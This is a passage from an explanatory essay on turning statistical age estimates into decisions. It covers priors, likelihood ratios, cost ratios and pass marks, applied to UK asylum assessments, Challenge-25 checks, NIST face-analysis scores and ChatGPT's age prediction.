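Mostad and colleagues also describe a way of choosing a prior from the list without using nationality. If documents and statements from teachers support a claim to be under 18, the caseworker picks a prior in which most people are minors. If there are no documents and the statements suggest an adult, the caseworker picks one in which most are adults. If the evidence favours neither, a prior with equal numbers of minors and adults may be best. This method is easier to defend than using nationality because the evidence is about the person, who can respond to it. But a teacher may be judging age from the pupil's face, and if the age estimate comes from a face-analysis program, the calculation would then count the same appearance twice.

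### Reporting without a prior

An expert can avoid choosing a prior by reporting only how likely the finding is at each age. Mostad and colleagues suggest telling a court what proportion of 17-year-olds, for example, have a fully mature knee and wisdom tooth. They think this may give people without statistical training a better idea of how precise the method is. For the constructed estimate of 19.0, the expert would say that people aged exactly 17 get that estimate 80% as often as people aged exactly 19, and people aged exactly 22 get it 61% as often.

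These figures are true in every population, because they describe only the program. But a court wants to know about the person's age, so it still has to combine the figures with some idea of the ages of the people who come before it. It may also misread "80%" as the probability that the person is 17.

Shortening the list to a single likelihood ratio for "minor" against "adult" brings part of the prior back, because the ratio averages over the ages within each group.

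Balla and colleagues' likelihood ratio of 5.67 is an average of this kind. Their sample had 160 male minors, with equal numbers aged 14, 15, 16 and 17, and 24 of the 160 (15%) were at stage H. Suppose, hypothetically, that all 24 were 16 or 17. In a population with no boys under 16, 30% of the minors would then be at stage H. The likelihood ratio would drop to 2.8, and a finding of stage H would raise a 41.4% prior probability of adulthood to 67% instead of 80%.

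Without an assumption about the ages within each group, the likelihood ratio could fall anywhere in a wide range. Suppose minors may be 13 to 17 and adults 18 to 25. An estimate of 19.0 is seven times as likely for a minor as for an adult if the minors are all almost 18 and the adults all almost 25, but seven times as likely for an adult if the minors are all 13 and the adults all 19. A likelihood ratio between two exact ages, such as 17 and 20, does not require this assumption.

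Another way to avoid a probability is to report a *minimum age*, the youngest age at which a reference study found the observed stage of development. If an examiner looks at several body parts, the examiner uses the highest of their minimum ages. The Study Group on Forensic Age Diagnostics, based in Münster, Germany, recommends this approach for cases that need the highest standard of proof. If the youngest person seen with a collarbone at a certain stage was 19, it is reasonable to treat someone whose collarbone is at that stage as an adult. Courts can understand this without statistics, and it gives young people the benefit of the doubt.

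Heldring and colleagues object that the minimum age ignores the harm of treating adults as minors. Adults may take up places and money meant for children, or escape prosecution. The minimum also depends on the reference study. A study with no participants under 17 can't produce a minimum below 17, however early some people mature. A larger study is more likely to include a very early developer, and one such person is enough to lower the minimum for everybody.

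For face analysis, the approach would hardly ever confirm that someone is an adult. In the constructed even population of 17,000 people, two or three 13-year-olds get an estimate of 19.0, so the minimum age for that estimate is 13. With regula-000, the minimum age would be at most 14 even for an estimate of 25 or over, since NIST found that about one 14-year-old in a thousand gets an estimate that high.

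### Young asylum seekers in the UK

The choice of prior matters for a current dispute in the UK, where officials must decide whether people who arrive alone are children. According to POST, there were 6,400 cases in the year to March 2026, and officials initially assessed 43% of them as adults. Of the people initially judged to be adults between July and December 2025, 17% later turned out to be children. A wrong decision can deprive a child of protection or house children with an adult who may be a danger to them.

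These figures may not provide a reliable prior. If the 17% applied to the whole year, about 7% of all the cases would move from adult to child, leaving roughly 36% adults and 64% minors. Sironi and colleagues expected about 71% adults. Suppose the minors are spread evenly over ages 14 up to 18 and the adults over 18 up to 25. An estimate of 19.0 with an error of 3 years then gives a 62% probability of being a minor with the British shares and 27% with those of Sironi and colleagues.

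However, the 64% is a weak basis for a prior. It comes from decisions rather than known ages, and a 2025 inspection found those decisions inconsistent. The calculation also corrects only one kind of mistake, because POST gives no figure for people first accepted as children and later found to be adults.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, plans to test face analysis in 2026 and may use it from 2027 to advise officials, who would still make the decisions. Human Rights Watch objected in 2025 that nobody had independently evaluated the technology in real-world settings. In 2026, the head of the British Association of Social Workers said assessment by social workers remains the best method. Some groups accept face analysis only as advice.

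An official who uses the estimate as advice still needs a prior. If the program reports only "19", each official has to judge what that means for the people who usually arrive, and two officials could reach very different judgments without either writing down a prior. Publishing the program's error rates at each true age, and the results for several stated priors, would at least let an applicant's lawyer see how much of the conclusion came from the photograph.

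## How should the probability be turned into a decision?

A visitor to the constructed adult venue who gets an estimate of 19.0 has an 11% probability of being a minor. The door staff still have to let the visitor in or turn them away, and either choice may be a mistake. To choose, they need to know how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the person is a minor. Suppose that treating an adult as a minor costs 1 unit and treating a minor as an adult costs B units. Treating the person as an adult then has an expected cost of p × B, and treating them as a minor has an expected cost of 1 − p. It is better to treat them as a minor when

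p × B > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1 / (1 + B)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, B is 1 and the cut-off is 50%. If passing a minor is ten times as bad as stopping an adult, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9%.

*Mathematically optimal decisions in forensic age assessment* derives the same rule in terms of odds: treat someone as an adult only if the odds of adulthood exceed B. The cost of each mistake includes the lost benefit of the right decision, so the cost of refusing an adult includes whatever the adult would have gained by getting in. Several guidelines on age assessment say that judging a child to be an adult is the worse mistake, which means B is above 1. The paper draws a higher figure, a B of 10 or more, from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. It uses values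 from 1 to 10 in its examples and treats the choice of B as an ethical one.

B can differ between settings. If a shop mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult loses a purchase. If officials make the same mistake and house an adult with asylum-seeking children, the adult may put those children at risk, so the error is more serious and B is smaller.

With B = 10, the rule treats a person with an estimate of 19.0 as a minor in all three constructed populations, because the probabilities of being under 18 (75%, 35% and 11%) are all above the 9% cut-off. At the adult venue, the rule turns away about 7.9 adults with this estimate for every minor. If B were 5, the cut-off would be 17% and the venue would admit this person.

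If B is high, the evidence may have no effect on the decision. None of the published odds for the twelve example priors is above 10, so with B = 10 the authority would classify every male as a child, even one with a fully mature knee and wisdom tooth. The paper uses this to show that choosing B = 10 "to be on the safe side" has a drawback. The result may not hold for the three priors with 90% adults, though, because their published odds for the most mature finding are too low and the correct odds may well be above 10.

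Any wish to protect children should go into B, not the prior. If a researcher adds extra minors to the prior to be cautious, and an official then applies B = 10 to the result, they count the caution twice.

### From a cut-off to a pass mark

With the constructed error, the probability of being a minor always falls as the estimate rises. Each population therefore has a single estimate at which the decision changes, and that estimate is the best pass mark. There is no simple formula for it, but it is easy to find by trying different estimates. With B = 10, we need the odds of being a minor to be 1 to 10. For an estimate of 22.0 in the even population, the odds are

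[Φ(−1.33) − Φ(−3)] / [Φ(2.67) − Φ(−1.33)] ≈ 0.090 / 0.905 ≈ 0.10

so the pass mark is about 22.0. For the other two populations, we multiply the same kind of fraction by the density ratio (minors per year of age over adults per year of age).

| Cost ratio B | Treat as a minor above | Pass mark, adult venue (constructed) | Pass mark, even population | Pass mark, teen-heavy service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
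| 1 | 50% | 14.7 | 17.8 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 17% | 18.1 | 20.9 | 23.5 |
| 10 | 9% | 19.5 | 22.0 | 24.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 23.2 | 25.0 | 26.9 |

The program and its errors are the same throughout the table. With B = 10, the teen-heavy service needs a pass mark almost five years higher than the adult venue does. The venue's pass mark can be as low as 14.7 because adults so outnumber minors there that most people with an estimate of 15 are adults.

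The cut-off applies to people with an estimate exactly at the pass mark, but it is easily misapplied to everyone who passes. In the even population, 9% of people with an estimate of 22.0 are minors, but minors make up only 1.6% of everyone with an estimate of 22.0 or over. Lowering the pass mark until 9% of everyone who passes is a minor would bring it to about 18.1. The program would then pass many people whose own probability of being a minor is far above 9%.

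### Costs that grow with distance from 18

So far, the penalty for treating a 17-year-old as an adult has been the same as for a 13-year-old. *Mathematically optimal decisions in forensic age assessment* also tries penalties proportional to the distance between the true age and 18. With B = 10, treating a 16-year-old as an adult then carries a penalty of 20 units, and treating a 20-year-old as a minor carries a penalty of 2. The probability p is no longer enough to make the decision, because it also depends on how far from 18 the person may be. Each possible age counts in proportion to its posterior probability times the penalty for a mistake at that age.

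In the constructed populations, this lowers the pass marks for B = 10 to 18.7 at the adult venue, 20.6 in the even population and 22.5 on the teen-heavy service. A visitor to the adult venue with an estimate of 19.0 would now get in. Minors with high estimates are mostly 16 or 17, so passing them now counts as a fairly small mistake, while many of the adults with the same estimates are several years over 18.

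The medical example changes in the same direction. For a male with a fully mature knee and tooth, under the triangular prior with 90% adults, the published figure that is compared with B rises from 4.31 to 11.01. With B = 10, his classification changes from child to adult, although the evidence and the prior are the same.

Whether these weights are reasonable depends on the setting. They treat refusing a 30-year-old as twelve times as bad as refusing a 19-year-old, which would be odd for a bar. A service could instead let the weight grow only for minors, which would raise the pass mark if 13-year-olds were its main concern.

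### What Challenge-25 assumes

According to POST, 25 is a common pass mark when the legal age is 18. Under the general rule, which Hanaoka and colleagues call Challenge-T, anyone estimated to be under T has to prove their age another way. They say that T depends on the legal age and the program's accuracy, and that an equally accurate program would need a higher T if the legal age were 21.

The table of pass marks shows that T depends on more than the legal age and the accuracy. We can also work backwards from a pass mark of 25 to the cost ratio B that would justify it. With the constructed error, B would have to be about 17 on the teen-heavy service, 96 in the even population and 440 at the adult venue. (Real programs make large errors more often than the bell curve predicts, which would raise the high pass marks in the table and lower these values of B.) A service that adopts Challenge-25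 is therefore making an assumption, perhaps unstated, about its users and the cost ratio.

A large B is easier to defend for Challenge-25 than for a plain refusal, because people who are stopped can still prove their age. An adult carrying a passport loses a minute. If nearly all adults can prove their age that easily, stopping one does little harm, and B might be closer to 100 than to 10. An adult without documents is no better off than under a plain refusal, so B should be smaller where many adults have none. The document check must also be more reliable than the age estimate, since minors who can borrow an older sibling's card will pass it.

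### Minors passed and adults stopped

NIST scores the two kinds of mistake separately. The formula for *ineffectiveness*, the weighted average of minors' false positive rates (FPR), is

ineffectiveness = Σ w × t × FPR / Σ w × t

The sums run over ages below 18, where w is the share of the population at each age and t is the probability that someone of that age would try to get past the check. *Inconvenience* is the corresponding average for adults, using the share whom the program stops. In the published scores, it covers ages 18 to 71 with equal weights. Hanaoka and colleagues considered the argument that adults younger than the challenge age should count for less because they should expect to be challenged. They rejected it on the grounds that a challenge age is needed only because the technology is imperfect.

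Their published scores for regula-000 on the application photographs show the trade-off.

| Pass mark | Ineffectiveness (minors passed) | Inconvenience (adults stopped) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% |

The ineffectiveness of 0.3% at a pass mark of 25 looks too low, since the same program passes 2.4% of 17-year-olds and 1.2% of 16-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues say they give younger ages less weight. In their example, 60% of 17-year-olds would try to pass but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds, so the probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each year younger. Applying those weights to the published rates for ages 14 to 17, with equal numbers at each age, gives an ineffectiveness of 1.9%, about six times the published score. Reversing the weights, so that 14-year-olds count most and 17-year-olds least, gives the published 0.3%.

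The same thing happens with hzailu-001. The stated weights give 48%, and the reversed weights give 29.3%, which is exactly the published score. The published ineffectiveness scores therefore seem to use the reversed weights, and they mostly measure how often 14-year-olds pass. With the stated weights, regula-000 would score 1.9% at a pass mark of 25 and 0.4% at 28.

Even a correctly weighted ineffectiveness score does not measure the share of minors among the people who pass. Suppose a program passes 1.9% of minors and 87.4% of adults in each of two groups of 10,000 people.

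| Hypothetical group | Minors passed | Adults passed | Minors among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 minors, 3,000 adults | 133 | 2,622 | 4.8% |
| 500 minors, 9,500 adults | about 10 | 8,303 | 0.1% |

The program has the same ineffectiveness and inconvenience in both groups, but the share of minors among those who pass is over 40 times as high in the first group.

The inconvenience score also depends on the adults' ages. At a pass mark of 25, regula-000 stops 12.6% of adults aged 18 to 71, but about 92% of a group aged 18 to 20 with equal numbers at each age. The 12.6% figure would therefore be far too low for a student bar.

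The two scores can still help with choosing a pass mark if someone supplies B and the share of minors:

average cost per person = B × share of minors × ineffectiveness + share of adults × inconvenience

For regula-000, raising the pass mark from 25 to 28 lowers the recalculated ineffectiveness by about 1.4 percentage points and raises the inconvenience by 6.4. The change is worthwhile if minors make up more than about 31% of the people checked when B = 10, or more than about 4% when B = 100. Both thresholds assume that the ages within each group match the weights in the scores.

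### ChatGPT and uncertain ages

A chat assistant has to decide how to treat a user even when it has no photograph or document. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether a ChatGPT account likely belongs to someone under 18. It uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and how their use changes over time. If the system predicts that the user may be a minor, ChatGPT restricts sensitive material, including graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play.

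OpenAI says that when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, "we default to a safer experience". Its earlier statement, *Building towards age prediction*, says more explicitly that this means the under-18 version. OpenAI explains why in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, which puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers and accepts that asking adults for identity documents compromises their privacy.

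In terms of the cost rule, OpenAI is choosing a B above 1. The 2026 announcement doesn't specify what probability counts as doubt, so it's unclear how far above. B = 2 and B = 10 could both be described as cautious, but an account with a 20% probability of belonging to a minor would get the adult version with B = 2 and the teen version with B = 10.

Adults wrongly placed in the teen version can confirm their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification company. This makes the mistake less harmful, as showing a passport does under Challenge-25, but some harm remains. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this has happened to adults, and that many mind being misjudged and having to hand over more personal details. Minors in the adult version have no reason to ask for a correction. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system's predictions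 can change over time, so it may still identify some of these minors later.

The 2026 announcement gives no error rate. The journalist Jon Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. As worded, this is a false positive rate, meaning that about 12 out of 100 minors would get the adult version. It isn't the share of adult-version users who are minors, or the share of adults who are in the teen version.

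Suppose the system classifies 95% of adults correctly. Minors then make up 1.4% of users in the adult version if 10% of all users are minors, and 11% if half are.

The 12% also depends on the cut-off. OpenAI could reduce this percentage by sending more doubtful accounts to the teen version, but would then misplace more adults. Whether that would be an improvement depends on B, which may be larger for a planned mode with erotic content than for the ordinary adult version.
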